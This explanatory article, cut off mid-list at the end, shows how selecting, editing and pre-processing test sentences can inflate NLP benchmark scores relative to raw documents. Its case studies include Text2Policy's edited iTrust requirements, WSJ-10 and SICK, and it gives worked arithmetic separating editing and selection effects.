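# Why benchmark results on curated datasets can overstate how well an NLP system works on real documents

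## From a raw document to a benchmark score

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with programs that translate human language, search it, answer questions about it or extract facts from it. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with an answer key and a scoring rule. Many benchmarks use a curated dataset, whose items people selected, cleaned, shortened, rewrote or composed before testing. The documents these systems later process in offices and hospitals have had no such treatment, so a benchmark score can overstate how well a system works for its users.

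Requirements documents, which state what a software project's program must do, illustrate the difference well. The following pair is invented.

A sentence in the raw document might read, "The nurse/physician enters the patient's ID [E1] and can view or edit the chart (billing notes excepted), after which the system logs the change and notifies the patient." After cleaning, it might read, "The nurse or physician enters the patient's ID. The nurse or physician can view or edit the chart."

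The code [E1] points to an error case elsewhere in the document. A program for analysing ordinary English sentences may have trouble with the code, the slash and the brackets. Cleaning removes them, but here it has also removed a prohibition (the exception for billing notes) and two duties of the system. Real datasets contain edits of this sort. For *Text2Policy*, Xiao, Paradkar and colleagues (2012) stripped such codes from the requirements of a health-care application because their program could not parse them.

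### The steps from page to answer

Getting from the file to the final answer takes up to six steps, and whoever built a dataset of separate sentences has usually done several of them already.

The first step is page conversion, which turns a PDF, scan or photograph into structured text, with the tables intact and the columns in the right order. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 models on 1,475 pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded one and one from real capture or sharing, such as a phone photograph of a printout. Scores are out of 100 and average the results for text, formulas and tables. On average, the models scored 3.34 points lower on the degraded versions than on the clean ones, and 11.61 points lower on those from real capture or sharing.

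Damage during document conversion carries over into later steps. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (2026) uses the same 975 questions to test intact and damaged conversions of the same pages. With one converter, 63.5% of answers matched the key when the output was intact. That fell to 56.2% after structural damage to about 0.1% of the page area, but only to 63.1% when an equally small area was simply erased. Conversion damage can't affect a sentence-level test, because its items are text from the start.

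The next step is sentence segmentation, which splits running text into sentences. In contracts, a full stop often doesn't mark the end of a sentence. *Precise Legal Sentence Boundary Detection for Retrieval at Scale* (Bommarito, Katz and Bommarito, 2025) gives the example of a clause on an employee's bonus that cites "Sec. 4.3(c)", which a standard splitter breaks after "4.3". On the paper's five legal datasets, only 62.1% of the boundaries that one common tool marked were real. Common splitters also often run two sentences together when the punctuation between them is missing (*Foundations and Evaluations in NLP*, 2025). In an example from *BoundRL* (2025), a splitter cut a block of JSON, a format for structured data, in half and joined the first half to the sentence before it. A system tested on a dataset with one sentence per line doesn't have to handle any of these cases.

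Tokenisation splits each sentence into words and punctuation marks. In the illustration, a tokeniser has to treat "nurse/physician" as one unit or as three. Even a low error rate per token can affect many sentences, because one wrong token spoils its sentence. *Document Parsing* (Dridan and Oepen, 2013) tested the tokeniser inside a widely used parser on newspaper text. The tokeniser scored 99.1 out of 100 on individual tokens but got every token right in only 86.8% of sentences. Many datasets come with the tokens already marked.

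A parser then assigns a grammatical structure to the sentence. Parsers learn from collections that consist mostly of full sentences with a verb and a final full stop, but real documents also contain many titles, table headers and list items. In *Automatic Manipulation of Training Corpora to Make Parsers Accept Real-world Text*, Kanayama, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024) found that Stanza, a parser that scored very highly in a shared competition, took the first word of "Recapture of the bridge" for a verb. It also labelled the German word for cutlery as a punctuation mark in a phrase without a final full stop. Dataset builders often drop such fragments. *SoK*, a survey of access-control research by Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello (2023), lists the removal of titles, list items, headers and footers among the usual first steps.

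The system must also find the relevant sentences. An access-control sentence states who may or may not do what with which resource, and most sentences in a requirements document don't. *Text2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used four source documents with a total of 2,335 sentences, of which 725 were access-control sentences. A test on only those 725 cannot measure how often a system would produce a rule from the other 1,610.

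The last step is to extract the answer, which in this example is a rule such as "nurse, edit, chart". The benchmark builder leaves this step to the system because it is the one being tested. But the answer key is based on the prepared text, so a system given the cleaned version of the example can get full marks even if its output leaves out billing notes.

### Scoring the output

Suppose that five sentences contain ten rules and that a system outputs eight, six of them right:

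| Sentence | Rules in the key | Rules in the output | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Precision is the share of outputs that are right, here 6/8, or 75%. Recall is the share of right answers that the system found, here 6/10, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%. When precision and recall differ widely, F1 is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average would be. One splitter that Bommarito and colleagues tested found 90.5% of the true boundaries, but its precision was 59.3%, so its F1 was only 71.6%.

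Exact match counts an output as right only if it is identical to the answer key. If it is applied to whole sentences, only sentences 1 and 2 count as right, which gives a score of 40%. The same output can score from 40% to 75%, depending on the scoring rule.

Exact match also depends on one annotator's wording. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, point out that it punishes a system for writing "appointment_details" where the key has "appointment_detail". They preferred to judge faithfulness: whether an extracted rule says what its source sentence says, with the key left out of it. Their system matched the key exactly on 30 to 64% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and was faithful on 95.7% of all 714. (The authors did the marking themselves, with help from a language model, but without seeing which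 system had produced which output.)

Scoring against a key can also overstate a system's accuracy. The group's earlier system, Text2NGAC, matched the key on 97.3 to 99.6% of the sentences in each of the same four datasets, but its outputs were judged faithful on 90.2%. The group wrote both the system and the key, which may account for part of the difference.

### Where test text departs from raw text

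Raw text is text as it appears in the source document, including symbols, lists, fragments, long sentences and errors. Test text can differ from it in four ways, and one dataset may combine several.

Benchmark builders may keep only some of the available items. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, began with 485 access-control statements and kept the 372 for which the dataset recorded a subject, an action and a resource. This filter leaves the wording unchanged, but it removes incomplete statements, which are plausibly among the harder ones.

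Builders may also edit items, as in the nurse's sentence above. These edits are very hard to detect unless the builders keep the originals, which let anyone compare the two versions and run a system on both.

Some tests give the system gold input, which consists of correct intermediate results, such as sentence and word boundaries, produced by human annotators. End-to-end evaluation scores the whole chain from raw text to final output, so early errors affect the score. Dridan and Oepen observed that parsing research had concentrated on gold input, while most people who used parsers fed them raw text. For a long time researchers had little choice, because the raw text behind the most popular English test set, newspaper articles from 1989, was hard to obtain.

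Finally, test items may be created for the benchmark instead of taken from real documents. Code4Policy, an earlier rule extractor, reached 99% F1 on policy text written by a language model. According to Habib and colleagues, such text lacks the compound sentences, chains of pronouns and ambiguous phrases of real documents. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* also uses pages created for the test, but it does so to ensure that their correct content is known exactly and that they are less likely to have appeared in models' training data.

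Domain shift is a separate problem, a difference between the text a system was built or tested on and the text it processes in use. It can occur even when nobody has prepared the text, since raw newspaper articles are still a poor sample of hotel reviews. Kanayama and colleagues counted how often a unit of text was a bare noun phrase. In a standard French parsing collection the share was 3.2%, against 36% in a sample of 100 units from French reviews. For German the figures were 6.1% and 28%. In English the pattern was reversed, with 23% in the parsing collection and 3% in the reviews. The English collection contains a good deal of informal web text, and selection for the review dataset seems to have favoured tidy sentences. So a set of customer reviews may be tidier than the text a parser was trained on.

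### Why builders prepare text

The most common reason for leaving messy sentences out of a dataset is probably the work of labeling them. Someone has to write the correct answers, and for access-control rules that person needs to know both security and the formal standard. Habib and colleagues describe their 725 sentences as comparable to or larger than the datasets in recent work, which had about 200 and 250. Experts also disagree about some labels. When a second annotator independently classified the sentences by type of rule, agreement was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when two people always agree. On one of the four documents it was 0.70. Each messy sentence adds to the labeling work and to the disagreement between annotators.

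Supplying gold tokens also makes parser scores comparable. The standard scoring program for one family of parsers assumes that the parser and the answer key divide the text into the same tokens, so it cannot properly compare parsers that split the text differently. Dridan and Oepen wanted more end-to-end testing but still credited this arrangement with two decades of great advances, because everybody was working on the same stable task.

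Sometimes the original documents are confidential. Xiao and colleagues tested their system on 25 use cases (step-by-step descriptions of how people use a program) from an IBM financial application they call only "IBMApp". They released the health-care texts and the collected policy sentences but not these use cases, so outsiders cannot check what the originals looked like.

Preparation can also isolate one skill. Habib and colleagues ran a simple extractor that needs to know what type of rule a sentence contains. Exact match was 40.9% when a model predicted the type and 44.7% when the researchers supplied the correct one. An end-to-end score alone could not have separated failures caused by wrong types from other failures. The comparison shows that wrong types lowered the score by 3.8 points, so most of the failures must have other causes.

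A score on prepared text is a valid measure of performance on that kind of text, but it shouldn't be used to predict performance on raw documents such as a folder of PDFs. A parser's F1 on gold tokens, for example, measures only how well it assigns structure when the token boundaries are already correct.

### What large language models change

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind current chatbots, accept raw text directly, including stray codes and brackets. Many also read page images, so one model can now cover most of the chain in a single pass. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, general-purpose models scored on average 9.30 points lower on real captures than on clean pages, while specialised systems that work in several stages scored 14.23 points lower.

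Many systems built on LLMs still split, filter or rewrite the text first. In Text2NGAC, a model scores each sentence for ambiguity and rewrites the unclear ones, dividing compound sentences and filling in missing subjects. A second model then checks that the meaning is unchanged. This process changed 245 of the 725 sentences. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's pipeline discards statements that are not policies, replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for and splits the text into single policies. Unlike a dataset builder's edits, this preprocessing is part of the system and also runs when the system is in use, so its errors count in the score.

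Whether this preparation helps is harder to establish. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also gave each policy statement to the same LLM in a single prompt, with no preparation. The single prompt produced code that compiled and passed every automatic check for 15.3% of statements, against 50.3% for the pipeline. Much of the gap arose because the single prompt produced no code for 295 of the 372 statements. On the 77 statements where both methods produced code, the single prompt succeeded on 74.0% and the pipeline on 90.9%. The pipeline also repairs its code after error messages, so the result does not isolate the effect of splitting and filtering. Even the unprepared input was one selected statement at a time, not a document. A newer system by Habib and colleagues skips the rewriting and gives the model each sentence unchanged, with the two before it for context. It was more faithful than Text2NGAC,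 but it also differs in its models and output format.

Retrieval-augmented generation also still uses segmentation. A program cuts documents into pieces, searches them and passes the best matches to an LLM. If the splitter has broken the bonus clause after "Sec. 4.3", a search for the bonus can return the first piece without the tax limits in the rest of the sentence.

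## How selecting and editing test sentences changes the score

A dataset builder can raise a score by leaving out hard sentences or rewriting them. A published score combines the two effects, but simple arithmetic can separate them.

### The editing part and the selection part

Let x be a sentence from the source documents, and let g(x) be its edited form. Let c(x) be 1 if the system handles x correctly and 0 if not, and let s(x) be 1 if the dataset builder keeps x and 0 if not. E[ ] is an average over sentences, and a vertical bar means "given that".

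The benchmark measures E[c(g(x)) | s(x) = 1], the accuracy on kept sentences after editing. The user wants E[c(x)], the accuracy on all sentences as they stand. The gap between them is the sum of two parts:

- Editing part: E[c(g(x)) | s(x) = 1] − E[c(x) | s(x) = 1]
- Selection part: E[c(x) | s(x) = 1] − E[c(x)]

Here is an invented example with 1,000 sentences, of which the builder keeps 700.

| Sentences | Number | Accuracy after editing | Accuracy on raw text |
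|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 700 | 86% | 72% |
| Dropped | 300 | – | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | – | 62.4% |

The system scores 86% on the benchmark. On raw text, it gets 504 of the kept sentences (72%) and 120 of the dropped ones right, for a total of 624 out of 1,000 (62.4%). Editing accounts for 14 points of the 23.6-point gap (86 − 72), and selection accounts for the other 9.6 (72 − 62.4).

The selection part also equals the dropped share times the difference in raw accuracy between kept and dropped sentences, here 0.3 × (72 − 40). So dropping a third of a document doesn't bias the estimate if the dropped sentences are as easy as the rest. The editing part can't be larger than the share of kept sentences that the builder edited, so editing 5% of them moves the score by at most five points.

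Either part can be negative. A careless edit might delete the noun that a later pronoun refers to, which makes the text harder.

### When nobody scored the dropped sentences

An evaluator can calculate the selection part only after running the system on the dropped sentences and marking the answers. If nobody did this in the example, we would know only that the system got 504 kept sentences right and could have got anywhere from 0 to 300 dropped sentences right. Raw accuracy would therefore be between 50.4% and 80.4%.

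These limits are called worst-case bounds because they require no assumption about the missing results. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, credits the approach to Charles Manski's 1989 work. The interval is exactly as wide as the missing share, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains for missing data in general. Here the interval is 30 points wide, and testing thousands more kept sentences would not narrow it.

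Assuming that the dropped sentences resemble the kept ones gives an estimate of 72%. That assumption is hard to believe if the builder dropped sentences for being difficult, and in the example the estimate is 9.6 points too high. Assuming only that the dropped sentences are no easier than the kept ones gives a range of 50.4% to 72%.

Even these bounds require a raw score for the kept sentences. If a builder publishes only the 86% and may have edited every sentence, the raw accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

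### The effect of sentence length

Benchmark builders often drop or split long sentences, so a system's accuracy on long sentences can affect how much both selection and editing change its score. *Characterizing the Errors of Data-Driven Dependency Parsing Models* (McDonald and Nivre, 2007) compared two leading parsers of the time on 13 languages and found that both did worse on longer sentences. One of them, MaltParser, made decisions in sequence without revising them, so an early mistake could cause later ones. Short sentences gave it fewer chances to make mistakes. The two parsers were practically tied overall, at 80.8% each, but MaltParser tended to do better on short sentences, so it would probably have scored higher than the other parser on a test set of short sentences.

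Keeping only short sentences raises a parser's score more on some kinds of text than on others. Caines, McCarthy and Buttery (2017), in *Parsing transcripts of speech*, ran a widely used parser on telephone conversations and measured the share of words that it attached to the right word. The average was 75.3% for stretches of up to 10 words and 50.6% for those of 11 to 20. On their figures, keeping only the short stretches would have raised the overall average from about 69% to 75%. In their sample of web text, the same selection would have added only half a point, because the parser's score was still 73.1% on sentences of 31 to 40 words.

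Later parsers used pre-trained language models, which represent each word in its context. In *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing*, Kulmizev, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2019) found that parsers using one such model, BERT, did better on sentences of 31 to 40 words than on sentences of 1 to 10. This pattern is exaggerated because the result pools 13 languages, and the languages with high accuracy had more sentences of middling length. Still, in almost every language, accuracy fell less steeply with sentence length than it did without these models.

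A more recent parser shows hardly any decline over the usual range of sentence lengths. On the standard newspaper test set, the parser in Kim and Ko (2025), *Dependency Parsing with the Structuralized Prompt Template*, scored 97.2% both on sentences of up to 10 words and on those of 41 to 50. Above 50 words it scored about 95%, but only 36 of the 2,416 sentences were that long, so this is weak evidence of how well it would parse documents full of very long sentences.

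Length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. In *Improved statistical measures to assess natural language parser performance across domains*, Plank (2010) tested three parsers on Dutch Wikipedia articles and found little or no correlation between an article's average sentence length and accuracy. Accuracy fell more clearly as the wording became less like the newspaper text used in training, with correlations from −0.33 to −0.68. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that a grammar-based parser handled 94 to 95% of news sentences written by people but almost 99% of those written by the newest language models, although the machine-written sentences were 15 to 30% longer. So replacing unusual wording may remove the main difficulty from test sentences even if their length stays the same, and shortening them may not.

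### Errors hidden by gold input

Using gold input is also a form of editing, and the resulting score excludes errors the earlier steps would have made. In a chain of two steps, the share of items that come through intact is the success rate of the first step times the success rate of the second on the items that reach it. If six steps each succeed on 95% of items and their errors are independent, only about 74% of items come through intact.

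Xiao and colleagues tested Text2Policy's two main steps separately. In the requirements of iTrust, the health-care application, the system found 103 of the 117 access-control sentences (88.0%). For the second test, the researchers supplied 217 access-control sentences, and the system extracted the right rules from 187 of them (86.2%). If the errors are independent, the system would complete both steps correctly for roughly 76% of access-control sentences (0.880 × 0.862), ten points fewer than the extraction test alone suggests.

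The 76% is only an illustration, because the two figures come from partly different sentences. Of the 217 supplied sentences, 117 came from the iTrust use cases and 100 from published articles and websites. The errors at the two steps are probably not independent either, because both steps rely on the same parser, and Xiao and colleagues trace failures at both to its trouble with long phrases. If the same sentences tend to fail twice, more than 76% get through both steps. If the 86.2% also holds for the iTrust sentences, the true share could be from 74.2%, if no sentence fails at both steps, to 86.2%, if the failures overlap as much as possible.

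The extraction test also could not reveal false alarms. In the iTrust use cases, Text2Policy picked out 16 sentences that stated no rule. One began "The instructions can contain numbers", where "can" matched a pattern for permissions.

### Edits that favour one system

Builders may choose what to edit based on their own system's errors. Suppose system A gets 70 of 100 raw sentences right, and 20 of its failures are due to slashes and codes. System B handles slashes and codes but makes errors on pronouns, and it gets 75 right. If the builder of A removes the slashes and codes, A scores 90 and B still scores 75, so the ranking reverses although neither system has changed.

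There is good evidence of a similar bias in answer keys. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) made three keys for the same 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For one key, a person annotated each sentence from scratch and a second person corrected the result. For the other two, people corrected the output of a parser, Turbo for one key and RBG for the other. The scores below are the share of words for which each parser chose both the right link and the right label.

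| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers tied on the human-written answer key, but each won clearly on the key made by correcting its own output. The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a value that is already there. People correcting a parser's output kept some choices they would not have made themselves. Where the parser-based keys differed from the human-written one, judges who did not know which was which preferred the human version 57 to 64% of the time. The experiment changed only the answers, so it doesn't measure how much rewritten sentences favour a system. But it does show that a test based on one system's output can produce a winner where there was a tie.

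### Benchmarks filtered to be hard

Selection can also make a system look worse than it is. If the builder in the first example had kept only the 300 sentences on which the system was 40% accurate and left them unedited, the benchmark would have understated raw accuracy by 22.4 points.

Some dataset builders deliberately remove easy items, because the best systems already score close to the maximum on ordinary ones. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied an automatic filter that removes items that simple classifiers can solve using a chosen model's representation of the text. They applied it to MNLI, which tests whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another. Most of their 18 models scored between 80 and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above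 45%, only slightly better than chance.

The choice of filtering model also affected the ranking. Each model dropped several places when the researchers used it as the filter, except for the weakest models, which were already near the bottom. This is the reverse of what happened to systems A and B, because here the test concentrates on the filtering model's weaknesses. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators had disagreed, so some of the lost points may reflect doubtful reference answers.

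### Reweighting by type of item

If a benchmark's only problem is the wrong mix of items, an evaluator can correct the score afterwards by calculating accuracy for each type of item and weighting each result by how common that type is in the user's documents. Statisticians call this post-stratification or, in a more general form, importance weighting. For example, a system that scores 90% on short sentences and 60% on long ones would score 84% on a benchmark in which 80% of the sentences are short. Its estimated accuracy on documents with equal numbers of short and long sentences is 75%.

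Each group's share of the score can come from usage logs, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes, or from the full set of items before selection. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses the full set for a dataset of prompts rewritten in different styles. Some rewrites failed, and failure depended on difficulty, so the remaining prompts could include too many easy ones. To correct for this, the paper sorts the original prompts into ten groups by how well models did on them, then gives each group the share of the score it had before rewriting.

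Changing how much each type of test item counts toward the score can also change which system ranks first. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) tested search methods that find skills for AI agents. With each method's answers unchanged, one method led when a certain type of query didn't count, and another led when that type made up half the score or more.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a limit on how far the wrong mix of easy and hard items can distort a comparison between two models. They place items on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and show that the measured difference in accuracy is wrong by at most L × W. L is the fastest rate at which the difference between the models' accuracies changes along the scale, and W is the average distance that items would have to move for the benchmark to match the intended mix. With L = 0.5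 and W = 0.1, the limit is five percentage points, so a model with a six-point lead on the intended mix will also lead on the benchmark. Of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined, 10 were at least 0.1 away from an even spread of difficulty.

Reweighting requires that accuracy within each sentence type be the same in the benchmark as in use, and that the benchmark contain every type that occurs in use. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out equivalent conditions for a related problem. Selecting and editing sentences can violate both conditions. If the builder tidied the long sentences or dropped the worst of them, the 60% is too high for long sentences in raw documents, and giving it more weight doesn't correct it.

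A type missing from the benchmark is a more obvious problem, because it has no accuracy figure to weight. The formula for deployment-weighted scores in Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, assumes this case does not occur. Suppose a fifth of the user's text consists of list items, the benchmark has none, and short and long sentences make up the rest equally. The sentences contribute 60 points (0.8 × 75), and the list items could add anything from 0 to 20, so the estimate ranges from 60% to 80%. Running the benchmark again doesn't narrow that range. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty where a benchmark has no items, no number of repeated runs will reliably detect the improvement.

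## What dataset builders record doing to their sentences

To separate the effects of editing and selection, an evaluator has to know what the dataset builder changed and what they dropped. Often the only source is the builder's description, which may be a few sentences in a paper's experimental setup section. Xiao and colleagues gave an unusually specific description for Text2Policy. Researchers were still testing systems on the same requirements document in 2026.

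### How Text2Policy finds a rule

Text2Policy reads requirements documents and writes access-control rules in XACML, a standard language for rules that software can enforce. Each rule has a subject, an action, a resource and an effect ("permit" or "deny").

The system depends on a shallow parser, which marks the main phrases of a sentence without working out its full structure. The parser's lowest layer combines words into noun and verb groups, later layers join these into longer phrases and look for clause boundaries, and the last ones label the subject, main verb and object. In "An HCP should not change a patient's account", where HCP stands for health care personnel, the subject is "An HCP" and the main verb group is "should not change".

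Text2Policy then compares the labelled phrases with four patterns:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Modal verb | An HCP can view the patient's account |
| Passive verb followed by "to" | An HCP is allowed to view the patient's account |
| Expression of access | An HCP has read access to the patient's account |
| Expression of ability | An HCP is able to read the patient's account |

It discards any sentence that fits none of them. A dictionary groups verbs by meaning, so "change" and "edit" both count as updates. Words such as "not", "never" and "disallow" turn the rule into a denial.

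Every later step uses the parser's labels. If the parser marks the end of a phrase in the wrong place, the sentence may match no pattern, and the system misses the rule.

The patterns suit the test text well, which gave the system an advantage apart from any editing. Xiao and colleagues inspected 217 access-control sentences and found that about 85% followed one style, in which a subject is followed by "can", "cannot" or "is allowed to", then an action and a resource. The test of rule extraction also used 217 sentences from the same sources.

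### The recorded edits

The main test document, the requirements of the open-source iTrust application, has 448 sentences in 37 use cases. The use cases drew on material from the US Department of Health and Human Services. Even the unedited document was partly coursework, because about 70 students and teaching assistants, along with instructors, revised the use cases each semester.

Xiao and colleagues say that they preprocessed the use cases so that Text2Policy could handle the format. They list four kinds of edit:

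| Edit | Specific reason given |
|---|---|
| Removing symbols such as [E1] and [S1] | The system could not parse them |
| Replacing a name with the bracketed remark after it | None |
| Replacing slashes with "or" | None |
| Splitting sentences longer than two or three lines | Their length made the parser less precise |

The edit to bracketed remarks does part of the extraction before the system runs. In the paper's example, "A user (an LHCP or patient)" becomes "an LHCP or patient", where an LHCP is a licensed HCP. A system given the original has to use the brackets to work out who the vague subject "a user" refers to, but in the edited version the right answer is already the grammatical subject, where Text2Policy looks for it.

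Splitting long sentences can raise a system's score even if its output is no better. Suppose a sentence states three rules and the system extracts two of them correctly. If a sentence counts as right only when all its rules are right, the system scores 0 out of 1. If an editor splits the sentence into three, one for each rule, the same output scores 2 out of 3.

Xiao and colleagues don't say how many sentences they edited or whether anyone checked that the edits preserved the meaning. It is also unclear whether 448 is the number of sentences before or after the splitting. They did put the edited use cases on their project website, where other researchers could inspect them.

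*Automated Extraction and Validation of Security Policies from Natural-Language Documents* (Xiao, Paradkar and Xie, 2011) lists the same four edits in almost the same words, more than a year before the better-known paper.

### Scores and remaining errors

On the edited iTrust text, Text2Policy found access-control sentences with an F1 of 87.3%. In a separate test, it extracted rules with 86.2% accuracy.

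Long phrases still caused errors, even though Xiao and colleagues had already split the longest sentences. The system missed the 13-word sentence "The LHCP can select a patient to obtain additional information about a patient" because the parser failed to recognise the phrase beginning "to obtain". In other sentences, a long phrase kept the system from extracting the resource. The system also mishandled a rule about "any subject" whose e-mail name was in a certain domain, because it could not process the phrases that limited the subject. The parser would probably have done worse on sentences of three lines, but the paper contains no test of this.

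The earlier report also traces errors to the parser. In 2011 the system missed only two access-control sentences in the iTrust text, both of which said that an administrator "is not allowed through the system interface to delete" an entry or modify part of it. Xiao and colleagues blamed the phrase "through the system interface", which separates "is not allowed" from "to delete". The 2012 paper lists among the system's successes a sentence identical to the first half of the two it had missed, including that phrase. The authors may have split the sentence, shortened it for print or improved the parser. They don't explain the difference, so a reader can't tell whether the system or the text had changed.

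The 2011 report counts 10 access-control sentences among the document's 448, while the 2012 paper counts 117. The counts probably differ because the 2011 system kept only prohibitions from use cases, on the grounds that negative sentences tended to be real policies. It missed two of the 10, which lowered recall to 80%, with precision at 100%.

Rule extraction was more accurate in 2011, at 92.2% (106 of 115 sentences). Only 10 of those sentences came from iTrust, compared with 117 of the 217 in 2012. If the system performed the same on the sentences common to both tests, it got only about 76 to 80% of the added iTrust sentences right. This estimate is rough because the system may have changed and the papers don't list the shared sentences. Still, it suggests the iTrust sentences were harder than the collected ones, even after editing.

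Neither paper gives a score on the unedited use cases. The edits were meant to help the parser, so they probably raised the scores, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### The IBM use cases

In their 2012 paper, Xiao and colleagues also test Text2Policy on use cases from the proprietary IBM application. They describe no edits to this text, but they may have made some without reporting them.

| Measure | iTrust | IBM application |
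|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the use cases | 448 | 479 |
| Access-control sentences | 117 | 24 |
| F1 for finding them | 87.3% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy of extracted rules | 86.2% (includes 100 sentences from elsewhere) | 87.5% |
| Accuracy of extracted action steps | 82.7% | 81.3% |

(An action step is a sentence such as "The patient views the access log", from which the system derives an access request to check against the rules.)

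Xiao and colleagues suggest that proprietary use cases are often better written than open-source ones and follow simple grammatical patterns. Text2Policy's false alarms support this. Among sentences it should have ignored, it wrongly picked out 16 of 331 in the open-source iTrust use cases and none of 455 in the proprietary IBM ones. If false alarms were independent and equally likely in both documents, the chance that all 16 would fall in iTrust would be about one in a million. They aren't fully independent, since a document repeats its phrasing, but the difference is still hard to attribute to chance.

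The rest of the comparison is weaker. The system missed one of the 24 access-control sentences in the IBM text, but the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 80 to 99%, which includes the 88% recall on iTrust. On rule extraction, one more error would have put the IBM score below the iTrust score. The action-step result, based on far more sentences, was slightly lower for IBM, which doesn't fit the idea that the IBM text was simpler throughout.

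If the IBM text was unedited, raw text gave a higher score than prepared text in this case. The iTrust edits could still have affected the score, because the documents differ in much more than how they were prepared.

### Later descriptions of the iTrust text

In *RAGent*, Jayasundara, Archchilage and Russello (2024) present a system that uses language models to generate access-control policies. They say they evaluated it on "real-world high-level requirement specifications", and cite the Text2Policy paper and a later one that used another version of the iTrust text. This is a fair description of the document's origin, since iTrust is a working application, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the sentences are unedited.

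Two papers from November 2026 also report tests on the Text2Policy version. In the Text2NGAC paper, Habib and colleagues call it "the standard iTrust corpus" of the Text2Policy work and describe their sources as real-world policy documents. They don't mention the 2012 edits in the main text. They write that the reported accuracy applies to "the corpora's original wording", which in context means the wording before they paraphrased some sentences for a separate test. The "raw sentences" they gave to competing systems are sentences that Text2NGAC had not yet rewritten. Both phrases are accurate within the paper, but they refer to text as it appears in a dataset, which may differ from the source document.

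In the paper on their newer system, NGAC-IR, Habib and colleagues say that they use Text2Policy's version of the iTrust text. They call their four datasets "the standard public benchmarks" and warn that real policy documents may be longer and less regular. Splitting long sentences and removing symbols would contribute to this difference, but the paper doesn't mention those edits, so a reader would have to go back to the 2012 paper to learn of them.

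The 2026 files may not contain the same sentences as the edited use cases of 2012. Both versions have 37 use cases, but Text2NGAC's has 471 sentences instead of 448, and 234 access-control sentences instead of 117. A broader definition of access control explains some of the increase in access-control sentences. For example, Habib and colleagues count "An HCP creates patients" as a permission, whereas Text2Policy would treat it as an action step. They also include 54 sentences about duties of the system or about what belongs to what. The 23 extra sentences in the total have no published explanation, but they could come from splitting the text differently or from using a different copy of the document.

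The number of access-control sentences in nominally the same document has therefore gone from 10 to 117 to 234. That difference alone means scores from the three papers are not comparable, regardless of what the edits did.

### WSJ-10 and SICK

Some other datasets are defined partly by how their sentences were prepared. One is WSJ-10, a standard test for unsupervised parsing, in which a program must discover sentence structure without seeing any sentences that people have already analysed. In *A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction*, Klein and Manning (2002) removed punctuation from the *Wall Street Journal* sentences in a large annotated collection and kept those with at most ten words. This left 7,422 sentences, about 15% of the total. The limit made them comparable in length to the air-travel queries used to test earlier systems.

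The restriction makes the problem much smaller. If every phrase divides into two parts, a 10-word sentence has 4,862 possible structures, while a 20-word sentence has about 1.77 billion. Removing punctuation may make the problem harder, because commas often mark the edges of phrases. Klein and Manning's program reached an F1 of 71%, which was an advance in learning structure from short sentences, but that score doesn't measure how well the program would analyse a whole newspaper article. In the main experiment, human annotators also supplied the word classes, such as noun and verb, that the program used as input.

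The name "WSJ-10" at least reminds readers of the ten-word limit on sentence length. Someone who sees only "71% on the *Wall Street Journal*" would wrongly think the score covers sentences of any length.

SICK tests whether a system can judge how closely two sentences are related in meaning and whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Marelli, Menini and colleagues built its roughly 10,000 sentence pairs from descriptions of photographs and videos, as they report in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (2014). They first normalised the descriptions, for instance by changing past-tense verbs to the present. They then made variants, such as negated versions, and paired the resulting sentences.

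SICK was designed to test how systems combine the meanings of words, so it leaves out names of people and places, idioms and telegraphic language, which the models it was built for were not meant to handle. A high score is evidence that a system can combine word meanings in plain, complete sentences, but it is poor evidence of how the system would handle captions as people write them, which are often fragments and may well contain names.

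In both SICK and the edited iTrust text, the limits of a type of system helped determine what the test contained. But Marelli and colleagues state SICK's exclusions in their abstract and present them as the purpose of the dataset. The iTrust edits appear in one paragraph on setup, and the abstract of the 2012 paper describes the sources only as software documents and use cases, so later users are much more likely to overlook the edits.

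### What a dataset description should state

Records like these show that someone changed or selected the text, and sometimes why. They seldom show how much this affected the score, because measuring that requires testing the system on the original sentences too. Even a count of the edited sentences would help, because it would set an upper limit on how much of the score the edits could explain.

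The absence of a record also proves little. Builders who describe their edits expose themselves to criticism that others avoid by leaving them out, so a dataset with documented edits isn't necessarily more heavily edited than one without. A useful description would state:

- the source document, its version and where to find the original text
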